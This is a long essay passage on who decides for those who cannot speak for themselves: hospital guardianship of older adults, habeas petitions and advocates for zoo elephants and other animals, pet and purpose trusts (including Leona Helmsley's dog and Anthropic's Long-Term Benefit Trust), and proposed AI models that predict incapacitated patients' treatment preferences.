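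*Hospital-Initiated Guardianship for Older Adults*, published by Shannon Clare, Kahli Zietlow and colleagues in November 2026, gives some of the first detailed figures on the outcomes of hospital guardianship petitions. They followed 236 patients over 60 whom the University of Michigan's hospital referred for guardianship between 2019 and 2024. Courts granted 91 percent of the petitions, according to Kornicki's *WHO GETS COMFORT* (2026). Of the 211 patients who got a guardian, just over half got someone they knew. The others got a professional, and Michigan Medicine's *Court appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care of highly* (2026) describes these patients as especially vulnerable.

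The hospital filed for guardianship after about a month on average. Nearly all the patients had come from their own homes, and 20 percent went back. The study has no comparison group of equally ill patients without guardians, so these figures can't show that guardianship works as "an intake door" to institutions, although Kornicki (2026) takes them as proof of this in *THE HOSPITAL PIPELINE*. She reports that 80 percent of those with professional guardians went somewhere other than home, the same share as among all patients. The type of guardian therefore seems to have made little difference to where people went, and illness probably made more.

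Whatever their insurance, patients with a guardian they knew were much more likely to see the palliative-care team, which treats pain and other symptoms in serious illness. This may have made them more comfortable. A relative may ask for palliative care when a professional guardian with many clients does not think of it, or patients whose relatives were present may have differed in other ways.

*End-of-Life Care for Persons Under Guardianship* found no such gap among veterans who died in Veterans Health Administration care. Those under guardianship were about as likely as similar patients to have a palliative consultation, but they spent longer in intensive care. The study did not separate professional guardians from relatives, so its results are compatible with the earlier finding. Its case histories suggest that limits on guardians' authority contributed to the longer stays, as did family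 conflict and illnesses that kept changing course.

Those limits vary. Some states prohibit public guardians from agreeing to a do-not-resuscitate order. At Memorial Health, a hospital in Georgia, a court-appointed guardian usually cannot decide alone to withdraw life support, and much depends on the doctor's opinion, according to *Court Appointed Guardians for Unrepresented Patients*. Such rules would have restrained Fierle, but they can also keep a dying patient on a ventilator for weeks because the guardian isn't allowed to end treatment. Requiring a quick outside review would protect patients better than a ban, both from losing treatment wrongly and from being kept on it too long.

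### Speed, independence, knowledge and cost

In 2016 the American Geriatrics Society held that a team should make these decisions under a written policy, with reasons, oversight and a way to appeal. In a 2020 joint policy for intensive care, the society and the American Thoracic Society recommended that a diverse committee decide instead of the treating doctors, even where state law would let hospitals do less. The table roughly compares the models.

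| Model | Speed | Independence | Knowledge of the patient | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | Hours | None | Medical facts, and little else | Almost nothing |
| Californian team | Days | One outside member | Good if staff have cared for him for months | Staff time and a public office |
| Professional guardian | Weeks or months | Good on paper, but the hospital may choose and pay the guardian | Usually none at first | Lawyers, fees and extra hospital days |
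| Volunteer guardian | Weeks | Good if an outside body supervises | None at first, but time to learn | Training and supervision |
| Doctor with English advocate | Days | The advocate is independent, the doctor is not | Whatever the advocate can find out | Public money, a few hours' or days' work |

For a single decision like the one about Walter's tube, the English advocate seems like the best option. Someone from outside talks to Ray and reads the records, and Walter loses no rights. An American hospital could get much of the same benefit by adding an outsider to its ethics committee and having that person visit the patient first.

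But a committee's or advocate's involvement ends after the decision. If Walter starts pulling at his tube next spring, somebody has to notice and ask whether he still needs it. This is why the geriatricians also want patients with lasting incapacity to have continuing access to one surrogate who knows them. A volunteer guardian with one patient could fill that role, while a professional with a hundred clients is more likely to hear about the tube from the nursing home, if at all.

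## Happy the elephant and court representation of animals

A court can appoint someone to decide for a patient like Walter who has nobody. American courts rarely do this for an animal, so campaign groups have sued in animals' names, although no one has appointed the groups to represent them. The best-known case concerned Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo in New York.

### Happy's petition

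Happy was about a year old when she was taken from the wild, and she came to the zoo in 1977 with another elephant, Grumpy. In 2002 two other elephants attacked Grumpy, and the zoo put her down because of her injuries. The zoo also put down a later companion who fell ill. After that Happy lived apart from other elephants, although she could sometimes touch trunks through the bars with Patty, one of Grumpy's attackers.

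In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, petitioned on Happy's behalf for a writ of habeas corpus, a court order that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. The group argued that elephants direct their own behaviour instead of merely reacting, and that any being with such autonomy has a right to liberty. It did not claim that the Bronx Zoo was breaking any law. Happy could not safely be set free, so the group asked for her to be moved to a sanctuary.

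The Nonhuman Rights Project's experts, some of whom had studied wild elephants for decades, described how elephants remember, grieve and solve problems. Happy was the first elephant known to recognise herself in a mirror. But the experts did not comment on her enclosure or care. The zoo's staff said that she was healthy, that even short moves within the zoo had upset her, and that leaving her keepers could do her lasting harm.

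New York's highest court rejected the petition by five votes to two. DiFiore (2022) wrote the majority opinion in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, and Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera each wrote a dissent.

The majority held that habeas corpus protects humans' liberty "because they are humans". Rivera called this circular, since the case was about whether any other animal has such a right. Wilson added that judges had used the writ to free enslaved people, whom the law treated as property, and wives whose husbands could legally confine them. The majority found the comparison "odious". Both dissenters denied equating anyone with an elephant, and said they meant only that a lack of legal status had never blocked the writ. The history shows that judges can extend habeas corpus without waiting for a legislature, but it is weaker evidence that they should extend it to elephants,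 because the enslaved people were human beings whose status the law had wrongly denied.

DiFiore also reasoned that legal rights tend to go with legal duties, which animals can bear neither "individually nor collectively". Wilson replied that babies and profoundly disabled adults have rights without duties. The word "collectively" suggests the answer that babies belong to a species whose other members can bear duties. But the majority did not explain why an individual's rights should depend on what other members of its species can do.

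The majority also objected that the group wanted Happy transferred, not released. Wilson found old English cases in which judges had used habeas corpus to move children between homes. In one, in 1774, Lord Mansfield took six-year-old Anne Bissell from her mother and, although the common law favoured her father, sent her to a school where both parents could visit.

Finally, the majority feared for farming, medical research and pet ownership, because it saw no clear way to decide which species would qualify. Wilson proposed weighing, case by case, the value of confinement to the animal, its captor and society against the value of release. The majority objected that this would depend on a judge's subjective view of where the animal would be "better off". Wilson answered that judges use the same standard for child custody. They do, but *Painter* may be an example of the subjectivity that worried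 the majority.

The dissenters were least convincing when they argued that domestic animals differ from Happy because humans have bred them to live in confinement. Breeding may make a pig easier to keep, but a sow in a narrow crate can still suffer. The majority was right that many farm animals have far less room than Happy did.

Rivera would have ordered Happy's immediate transfer to a 2,300-acre sanctuary in California. Wilson wanted a trial judge to hear the evidence first, which seems the better course, since nobody had tested the zoo's warnings about the move. No judge ever heard that evidence, and Happy died on 26 May 2026. Born Free USA's campaign page *Tell the Bronx Zoo* now asks the zoo to send Patty, its last elephant, to a sanctuary.

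### Rights, standing and whales

The law may protect an animal's interests without letting anyone sue in the animal's name. In New York, for example, it is a crime to torture a dog, and Wilson would say that the dog therefore has a right not to be tortured. But a prosecutor enforces that right, and the dog lacks standing, which is the ability to bring a claim. A baby has both rights and standing but still needs someone to choose a lawyer, so the choice of representative is a separate issue.

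*Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004) was decided on standing. According to *USA Federal Court Case*, an online case summary, a self-appointed attorney, Lanny Sinkin, named all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises the "Cetacean Community". He sued over a Navy sonar system that he said damaged their tissues and disrupted their feeding and mating.

The federal appeals court accepted that animals have many legal rights, in the sense that laws protect them. It also found nothing in the Constitution that stops Congress from letting animals sue, as corporations and ships already can. But Congress had not done so in the Endangered Species Act or the three other statutes in the case. Animallaw.info's *Marine Mammals* quotes the judges' holding that if Congress had wanted to let animals sue, it "could, and should, have said so plainly". The whales lost although some of these statutes protected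 them. Environmental groups that sued in their own names had already won limits on the same sonar in 2003, so other parties' lawsuits can sometimes help animals that lack standing.

The Nonhuman Rights Project sought habeas corpus in Colorado for Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, five elderly African elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (Berkenkotter, 2025), the state's highest court decided the questions of rights and standing together. It held that the habeas corpus statute covers "any person", that an elephant is not a person, and that the elephants therefore had no standing, however intelligent or autonomous they were. The court relied partly on a general definition of "person" in state law, which is awkward support for a rule limited to human beings because it includes corporations and trusts. The dictionary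 and the ordinary meaning of the word supported the zoo's position better.

American courts have continued to rule the same way. In July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal on behalf of chimpanzees at a zoo (Pluta, 2026, *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*). One justice, Elizabeth Welch, would have heard it (Coleman, 2026, *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*). That October a Pennsylvania appeal court rejected a petition for five elephants, adopting the trial judge's opinion and adding less than a page of its own reasoning. Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, wrote that "chattels" (movable property) "have no right to the Great Writ".

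The Hawaii Supreme Court heard arguments on 9 November 2026 about Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. An intermediate court had ruled earlier that year that elephants are not "persons" under the state's statute, according to blooloop's *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court* (2026). The justices had not ruled when the press reported the hearing.

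Some foreign courts, however, have ruled in favor of animals. An Argentine judge granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee called Cecilia in 2016 and sent her to a sanctuary in Brazil. Colombia's Supreme Court granted habeas corpus to a bear in 2017, though the country's Constitutional Court later rejected habeas corpus for animals. In 2014 India's Supreme Court held that parens patriae requires judges to look after animals' rights as well as people's.

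### Who may speak for an elephant or a macaque

Even if an elephant could sue, someone would have to decide what to ask for. Under *Whitmore v. Arkansas*, the 1990 death-row case, a person who wants to act as next friend must prove that the real party cannot appear. They must also prove that they are dedicated to that party's best interests, and perhaps that they have a significant relationship with that party.

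An elephant cannot appear in court for itself, so the argument is about who has the dedication and relationship to speak for it. The Colorado trial judge, Eric Bentley, asked who should be the "elephant Lorax", after the Dr. Seuss character who speaks for the trees. He answered that the zoo had "the more significant relationship" because it had fed and cared for the elephants for years, according to the Denver Gazette's *Judge dismisses petition seeking ‘personhood’ status, relocation of Cheyenne Mountain Zoo elephants*.

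The zoo was also the defendant. If only the party with the closest relationship may challenge a confinement, that party will often be the captor. The test would fail an elephant for much the same reason that it fails a foster child with nobody close. But Bentley had a point about the campaigners, who he found wanted a precedent for animals in general and not just a better home for five elephants. A neutral guardian ad litem appointed by the judge would have avoided both problems. The state's highest court did not decide this issue because it held that elephants had no standing at all.

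In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a campaign group appointed itself next friend to an animal. In 2011 a crested macaque in Indonesia took photographs of itself with a camera belonging to David Slater, a British photographer. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued Slater for infringing the copyright of the macaque, which it called Naruto. A primatologist who had studied Naruto was also a next friend but withdrew during the appeal, leaving only PETA, which had no particular connection with him.

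PETA settled after the appeal judges heard the arguments. Slater agreed to give a quarter of his future income from the photographs to charities that protect the macaques' habitat. The two sides then asked the court to dismiss the appeal and vacate the trial judge's ruling against PETA. The court refused both requests.

Judge Carlos Bea wrote that PETA had not shown a closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal, and that it seemed to use him as "an unwitting pawn in its ideological goals". PETA therefore failed the relationship requirement in *Whitmore*, and probably the dedication requirement too. The court also held that nobody can be an animal's next friend unless Congress allows it. It considered itself bound by the whale case to accept that Naruto himself had constitutional standing, but dismissed his claim because the Copyright Act does not let animals sue.

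Bea's criticism of the attempt to erase the ruling is fair, because erasing it would have helped PETA in later cases and done nothing for Naruto. The criticism about the money is less fair, because a macaque cannot spend royalties and protecting his forest may be the only way he could benefit from them.

### Appointed advocates in Connecticut and Zurich

In 2012 a Connecticut man starved, beat and strangled a dog named Desmond. He entered a diversion programme that let him avoid a criminal record. In the following years, about 80 percent of the state's animal-cruelty cases ended in dismissal or without a prosecution. In 2016 the legislature passed Desmond's Law, which lets a judge appoint a volunteer lawyer or a supervised law student as a separate advocate in cases about the welfare or custody of a cat or dog. The judge can do this with or without a request from one side.

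The advocate reads the veterinary and police records, talks to the vet and the animal-control officer, and attends hearings. The advocate also gives the judge information and recommendations, for example on whether the defendant should get a diversion programme and whether to bar him from keeping animals. A busy prosecutor may not have time for this work. In an early case about three neglected pit bulls, a law student described the dogs' injuries and argued against diversion. The judge allowed diversion but barred the man from keeping dogs for at least two years.

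Formally, the advocate represents "the interests of justice", not the dog. That wording avoids the dispute over animals' legal status but leaves the advocate's role vague. Desmond was dead, so a harsher sentence could not have helped him. For a living dog, the most important decision may be whether it goes to a new home or waits in a shelter for months as evidence, and an advocate who focuses on punishment could neglect that.

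Judges made only a handful of appointments in the first eight months. Jessica Rubin, a University of Connecticut law professor who serves as an advocate with her students, published a favourable account of the programme and its cases in 2021. No study appears to have compared similar cases with and without an advocate. Judges probably appoint advocates in the worst cases, so such a study would face the same problem as the research on CASA volunteers. It would also have to record what happened to the animals, not just whether their owners were convicted.

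From 1992 to 2010, the Swiss canton of Zurich had a practising lawyer represent animals' interests in cruelty prosecutions, with the right to read the files, attend hearings and appeal if a sentence seemed too light. Antoine Goetschel, the last to hold the post, handled 150 to 200 cases a year. In his most famous case, he represented a dead pike that an angler had taken about ten minutes to land. The court acquitted the angler. In March 2010, about 70 percent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to give every canton such a lawyer. Zurich abolished its post at the end of that year and passed the role to its veterinary office.

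The veterinary office knows more about animals than most lawyers do. But it also inspects farms and kennels, so a cruelty case may expose its own failure to act earlier. An outside lawyer would have less reason to overlook that failure.

In 2019 Maine passed a law like Connecticut's. New York has required divorce judges to consider a pet's best interests since 2021, and Spain adopted a similar rule at about the same time, but neither law gives the pet a representative.

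### Best interests without words

Deciding what is best for an elephant should in some ways be easier than deciding what is best for a child. Decisions about a child can involve religion or a choice between a conventional and a bohemian upbringing, and neither question arises for Happy. Health, company, space, and freedom from pain and fear cover most of what people would want for her, and scientists can partly measure several of these.

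| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, appetite and blood tests | Physical health now | Boredom or loneliness |
| Sore feet, or often lifting a foot | Possible pain | Whether a move would help at her age |
| Repeated swaying | Poor conditions, now or in the past | Which, since the habit can outlast its cause |
| Stress hormones in dung | How aroused her body is | Whether she is frightened or excited |
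| Which of two places she chooses | What she prefers today | Options she has never tried |

Both sides in Happy's case used this kind of evidence. The zoo relied on her appetite, her weight and her reaction to short moves. The campaigners relied on videos in which she did only five things. They considered just two of these, dusting herself and eating grass, to be normal. Both sides could be right, since an elephant can be physically healthy but lonely. It was harder to predict how she would cope with a long journey and unfamiliar elephants. Even the sanctuary conceded that unrelated elephants may not get on.

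Measurements cannot settle every dispute about values. Rivera thought that confinement harms an autonomous being however well its keepers treat it. On that view, good blood tests are irrelevant. In Hawaii, lawyers for two elephants made both kinds of argument. *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026) reports that they complained that the elephants had too little liberty and that a dirt floor was hard on their joints, though a vet could check only the second complaint.

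The greater difficulty is that an animal cannot correct its advocate. Mark Painter eventually told his father where he wanted to live, and Jenny Hatch could say which guardians she wanted. Happy could avoid another elephant or refuse to walk into a crate, but she could not say that the campaigners had misunderstood her or object to a settlement. In *Naruto*, Judge N. Randy Smith warned that an organisation can attribute its own aims to an animal and never have to answer for it. A zoo that says its elephant is content does not have to answer for that claim either.

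A federal court in Virginia found a partial solution in 2007, after the football player Michael Vick pleaded guilty in a dogfighting case. PETA and another large animal-protection group thought the dogs were too dangerous to save. The court had experts test each of about fifty dogs and appointed a law professor, Rebecca Huss, as their guardian to recommend what should happen to them. Nearly all went to foster homes or sanctuaries, and Vick had to pay about $928,000 for their care. Many later lived as ordinary pets, so both groups had badly misjudged them.

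The dogs had a neutral representative, and their behaviour could show whether claims about them were wrong. A judge considering a move like the one proposed for Happy could copy this by appointing a guardian with no stake in the zoo or the campaign, and having both sides agree in advance on what to measure. The guardian would check the same things a year after the move. It might be too late to bring the elephant back, but the next judge would have results from an actual move, which are better evidence than confident opinions from opposing experts.

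## Leona Helmsley's dog and trusts without a human beneficiary

An owner can provide for an animal by leaving money to a trustee, who has to spend it on the animal's care. She doesn't have to persuade a court that the animal has rights or can sue. But the animal can't complain if the trustee spends the money on something else. The most famous trust of this kind was for Leona Helmsley's dog, a white Maltese called Trouble.

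### $12 million for Trouble

Leona Helmsley, a New York hotel owner, died in August 2007 at 87. The Seattle Times' *Helmsley wills her dog $12 million* (2007) reported that her largest bequest was the $12 million she left in trust for her dog, Trouble. Her brother got $10 million. Two of her four grandchildren got nothing, "for reasons that are known to them", according to ABA Journal's *Helmsley Will*. The two sued, arguing that she had lacked the mental capacity to make a will.

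In April 2008 Judge Renee Roth of the Surrogate's Court in Manhattan, which handles wills, cut the trust to $2 million and sent the other $10 million to Helmsley's charitable foundation. The decision became public that June, according to the Associated Press's *Leona Helmsley's well-heeled dog loses $10 million* (2008). The cut was part of a settlement that gave the two grandchildren $4 million and $2 million, as Fox News's *Leona Helmsley's Dog Loses $10 Million of Trust Fund* reported. The dog's own trustees had asked for the cut, according to The Real Deal's *Judge reduces inheritance for Helmsley's dog* (2008).

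New York law lets a judge reduce a pet's trust if it "substantially exceeds the amount required for the intended use", according to a legal column on FindLaw. Carl Lekic, a hotel manager who looked after Helmsley's dog Trouble in Florida, swore an affidavit about the dog's expenses, which CBS News lists in *Leona Helmsley's Dog Loses $10 Million*.

| Expense | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Security guards | $100,000 |
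| Lekic's fee | $60,000 |
| Grooming | $8,000 |
| Medical care | $2,500 to $18,000 |
| Miscellaneous | $3,000 |
| Food | $1,200 |
| Total | $174,700 to $190,200 |

CBS and Fox relied on the New York Post, so they don't independently confirm its figure of about $190,000 a year. But the individual expenses add up to that figure if medical care is counted at its maximum.

With a budget of $190,200 a year and no investment income, $12 million would have lasted 63 years and $2 million ten and a half. The original $12 million would never have run out if it had earned 1.6 percent a year. Trouble was nine years old. The Week's *Gossip* reported that Lekic said $2 million would cover ten years, twice Trouble's remaining life expectancy. Most of the budget went to paying people, and without the guards and Lekic's fee, even $2 million would have lasted at least 66 years.

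Trouble died in December 2010, and the remaining money went to Helmsley's charity. If the dog's expenses stayed the same, they came to about $500,000 after the ruling, so the cut did her no harm.

The charity gained most from the smaller trust, because it got $10 million at once instead of after the dog's death. If the grandchildren's $6 million came out of the rest of the estate, which was mostly going to charity, the charity was still $4 million ahead before legal fees. Lekic's fee did not depend on the extra money. The trustees may have given up some income, since trustees often earn more from a larger fund.

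### Why trust law wanted a beneficiary

A trustee legally owns the trust's property but must use it for somebody else. If he spends it on himself, the beneficiary can sue him. The classic English case on what happens without a beneficiary is *Morice v Bishop of Durham*. As VanHofwegen recounts in *Morice v. The Bishop of Durham*, Ann Cracherode left most of her estate to the bishop for "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he chose, and her next of kin, William Morice, challenged the gift.

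Sir William Grant, who first heard the case in 1804, reasoned that if no court could control how the bishop spent the money, the bishop would in effect own it, which Cracherode had not intended. "There must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance," he said. Lord Eldon agreed on appeal in 1805, and the money went to Morice.

A gift to charity would have been valid, because the Attorney General can sue a charity's trustees. But benevolence and liberality can include a generous present to a rich friend, which is not charity. The phrase was also so vague that a judge could hardly have determined whether the bishop had complied with it.

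A public official's power to complain doesn't guarantee that a donor gets what she wanted. Helmsley also wrote a two-page "mission statement" asking for her entire charitable trust, worth $5 billion to $8 billion, to go to the care of dogs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Helmsley's billions--not millions--may go to the dogs* (2008). In 2009 a judge ruled that the trustees could choose the charities themselves. Of their first $136 million in grants, about $1 million went to dog charities. Animal-welfare groups objected in court and lost.

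### Horses, hounds and honorary trusts

English judges had meanwhile made an exception for animals. In *Pettingall v Pettingall* (1842), a man left £50 a year for the upkeep of his favourite black mare. His executor promised to look after her, and the judge let him keep whatever he did not spend. This gave him a reason to spend less on her care, but the judge added that the people entitled to the rest of the estate could come back to court if he neglected her.

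In *Re Dean* (1889), a man had left £750 a year, for up to fifty years, for the care of his horses and hounds. Mr Justice North accepted that nobody could force the trustees to spend the money on the animals, but he upheld the gift. He pointed out that courts already allowed trusts to build tombs and monuments, although nobody could enforce those either.

Later judges refused to extend the exceptions for animals and monuments. In 1945 Lord Astor put nearly all the shares in the company that owned The Observer into a trust for purposes such as international understanding and the independence of newspapers. Mr Justice Roxburgh held in *Re Astor* (1952) that the trust was void, because nobody could enforce it and its aims were too vague. He explained the earlier cases as "concessions to human weakness or sentiment". In *Re Endacott* (1960) a man had left his estate to a Devon parish council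 to provide "some useful memorial to myself". The Court of Appeal struck down the gift, and Lord Justice Harman described the older exceptions as "occasions when Homer has nodded", meaning lapses by good judges.

The ease of checking a trustee's work is a better reason than sentiment for treating trusts for animals differently from trusts for abstract purposes. Anyone can see whether a mare is thin, but a trustee charged with promoting international understanding could justify almost any expense.

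Americans call a trust like the one in *Re Dean* "honorary". The trustee may carry it out, but nobody can force him to. If he declines, he must give the money to the heirs, who are unlikely to object, so the animal's care depends on his willingness. The official comment on a uniform law, reproduced by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, describes such trusts as arguably mere powers of appointment, which allow someone to direct property but don't oblige them to. Aflatooni (2011), in the journal *Animal Law*, calls these gifts to pets "tolerated but unenforceable".

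### Enforcers

The Uniform Trust Code, a model law from 2000 that most American states have adopted, solves the problem by letting someone else enforce the trust. Section 408 covers animals and section 409 covers other non-charitable purposes. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Trust for care of animal*, that state's version of section 408, the owner can name a person to enforce the trust. If the owner doesn't, a court can appoint one. Anyone "having an interest in the welfare of the animal" can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. A neighbour who notices that a dog is starving can therefore petition the court without showing that the dog has standing, a requirement that has defeated many lawsuits brought for animals.

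Sections 408 and 409 have different time limits. The law has long restricted how long people can tie up property after their deaths. The traditional limit was the lifetime of someone already living plus 21 years, or only 21 years if the trust had no human life to measure by. The fifty years allowed in *Re Dean* therefore looks like a mistake. Section 409 keeps the 21-year limit, as PocketLaw's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* shows from Pennsylvania's text. Section 408 lets the trust last until the animal, or the last of several animals, dies, which can take more than 21 years for a parrot or a tortoise. The animals must have been alive during the owner's lifetime, so she cannot provide for their descendants for ever.

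A court can also reduce an excessive fund under either section. Under Missouri's version of section 408, *Mo. Ann. Stat. § 456.4-408*, the excess goes to the person who set up the trust or, after her death, to her successors, unless the trust directs otherwise. Those who would receive the excess therefore often have the best reason to call a fund excessive. The word "substantially" in New York's statute gives an owner a little more protection. The $2 million trust was large enough to keep paying for $100,000 of security, though Judge Roth could have decided that no dog requires it.

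The Cayman Islands created a more radical version in 1997, the STAR trust (Special Trusts, Alternative Regime). It can serve people, purposes or both, and has no time limit. Only an enforcer can sue the trustee, even when the trust has human beneficiaries, so a daughter who thinks the trustee is wasting the family's money must persuade the enforcer to act. Rich families like this because relatives can't sue to make the trust sell a family company. But if the founder appoints an old friend as enforcer and the friend does nothing, the trustee has almost as much freedom as the Bishop of Durham would have had.

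### Four people around one dog

A well-designed pet trust divides the work among people with different interests.

| Role | Job | Financial interest | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Invests the money and pays the bills | A fee, often larger for a larger fund | Overcharges, or does nothing |
| Caretaker | Looks after the animal | A fee that ends when the animal dies | Neglects the animal, or secretly replaces it |
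| Enforcer | Takes a bad trustee to court | Usually none | Loses interest, or dies first |
| Residuary heir | Receives what is left | A small fund and a short-lived animal | Objects to honest spending |

For each year that Trouble lived, Lekic earned $60,000 and the charity lost up to $190,200. His fee gave him a reason to keep her healthy. It would also give a dishonest caretaker a reason to secretly replace a dead dog with another white Maltese, which is why lawyers recommend microchips. The heirs have a financial reason to watch for this fraud and for theft by the trustee, since both reduce their inheritance, but not to report a caretaker who fails to take the dog to the vet.

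The enforcer is the only one of the four with no financial reason to prefer a particular outcome, but also has the least reason to act. Pashman Stein's *Protecting Pets* (2015), an article from a law firm, suggests that owners decide whether the caretaker must account to the trustee for expenses. It would make sense to send the enforcer those accounts as well, along with a yearly vet's report, because a vet can tell whether the dog is being fed, while receipts, as in audits of guardians, show only that somebody bought the food.

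### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A trust without a beneficiary can also help control a company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust with seats for five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a purpose trust under Delaware law. The trustees must use their powers to make the company balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its stated mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

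The trust holds a special class of Anthropic shares that pays nothing but elects a majority of the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published the day the company went public in November 2026, reports that this majority is four of seven directors. The trust resembles Lord Astor's, which also held a company's shares for broad public purposes. Delaware allows such trusts by statute, so the objection that defeated Astor's does not apply.

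Someone must still be able to hold the trustees to account, and humanity cannot sue them. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), lawyers who helped design the trust, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company can enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. (These terms may have changed when the company went public.) The stockholders are in much the same position as the heirs in *Pettingall*. They have strong reason to sue trustees who sacrifice profits without justification, but less reason to sue trustees who let the company take dangerous risks for profit, though some may care enough about the mission to do it anyway. The company is also an odd enforcer, because the trustees choose most of its board.

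Critics have focused instead on the possibility that stockholders might be able to overrule the trust. Morley and his co-authors confirm that a large enough majority of stockholders can change it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that the company has not publicly shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders dislike. Anthropic calls the provision a "failsafe" for an experimental design. The concern behind it is reasonable, since trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise make a serious mistake that nobody could correct. But how much the failsafe weakens the trust depends on who has the votes.

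Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. It also creates shares that let employees vote on a limited set of matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the trust protects the mission better from outside investors than from the people running the company.

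Some investors have the opposite complaint. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports critics' view that the trust and the founders' votes leave public shareholders little say. He also reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become the company's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to avoid annoying it, though there may be nothing improper in Cuéllar's move. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

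OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints all the directors of its commercial company and can remove them. Under its agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee within the non-profit can halt the release of a model. The agreement also gives the attorney general some ability to complain if the foundation gives up its powers. Anthropic's trust, on the terms its lawyers described, gives no public official that ability. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and an attorney general has to find out about a problem before acting on it. Anthropic could get some of the same protection by naming an outside enforcer with access to the trustees' papers and enough money to sue.

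## AI systems as substitute decision-makers

Relatives predict a patient's treatment choices correctly about two-thirds of the time, and some patients have no relative to ask. In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed that a statistical model could help predict these choices. More recent proposals involve training an AI system on the patient's own emails and records. A few research teams have tested early versions on people who could still say whether the prediction was right.

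### A predictor built from surveys

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how Rid and Wendler's "patient preference predictor" would work. Researchers would ask many people what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and record each person's age, religion, education, health, general values and relevant experiences. They would then fit a statistical model to find which characteristics are associated with which choices. When a patient lost capacity, staff would enter his details and get the probability that he would want a particular treatment.

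Walter, the invented 79-year-old, cannot swallow after a stroke. If 70 percent of the men in the survey who resemble him would refuse a permanent feeding tube, the model would put his chance of refusing at 70 percent. Doctors who followed that prediction for every such man would be right about seven times in ten. If the figure were 52 percent, the prediction would be almost useless, so the doctors need to see the percentage, not just a yes or no.

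Critics objected that even when such a prediction is correct, it fails to respect Walter because it rests on what other men want rather than on his own values. The objection has some merit, since the model would make the same prediction for a man with the same recorded traits who wanted to be kept alive no matter what. But if Walter mainly cared about getting the treatment he would have chosen, he had no reason to prefer a less accurate prediction based on more personal evidence.

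### A language model trained on one patient

Brian Earp and colleagues tried to answer the objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They proposed the P4, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) with extra training on material by or about one patient. That material could include earlier treatment decisions, health records, questionnaires, interviews, emails and social media posts.

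Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, explains the extra training, called fine-tuning. The base model has already learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning continues this process on Walter's writing, adjusting the model's internal numbers so that the words he used become more likely. Developers can give some material, such as his medical records, more weight by running it through more often. Someone then asks the model whether Walter would accept the tube, and it writes an answer.

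The model can also write a reason for its answer, such as a quotation from an email about a friend's illness. It generates the reason the same way it generates the answer, so somebody should check that the email exists.

Earp's team had not finished a prototype by early 2026. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the debate in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, where they answered their critics and said they were working on a prototype. Rid and Wendler are now among the co-authors, and another co-author owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

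Much of Earp and colleagues' optimism comes from outside medicine. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model predict each person's answers to survey questions. The model's accuracy was about 85 percent of the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later, so it was right less than 85 percent of the time. If people repeat themselves on 80 percent of questions, for example, the model is right on 68 percent, which is also the average score for human surrogates, though on quite different questions. Earp and colleagues describe the figure correctly, but then imagine a medical version with "something like 85% accuracy" and compare that with surrogates' unadjusted scores.

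Marchegiani adds that Park's team put the whole interview transcript into the model's prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. She doubts that years of someone's emails would fit in a prompt.

Two smaller studies suggest that personalising a model is difficult. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of a person's own choices about kidney patients, but their predictions of that person's other choices barely improved. A small conventional model trained on the same examples was right 82 percent of the time, or 76 percent in a version that allowed for indecision, so the examples contained useful information. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70 percent of patients' treatment choices in two experiments. In a third, it scored 53 percent after seeing five sample answers and 64 percent after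 ten, and then stopped improving. Newer models may do better.

### Predictions compared with people's own answers

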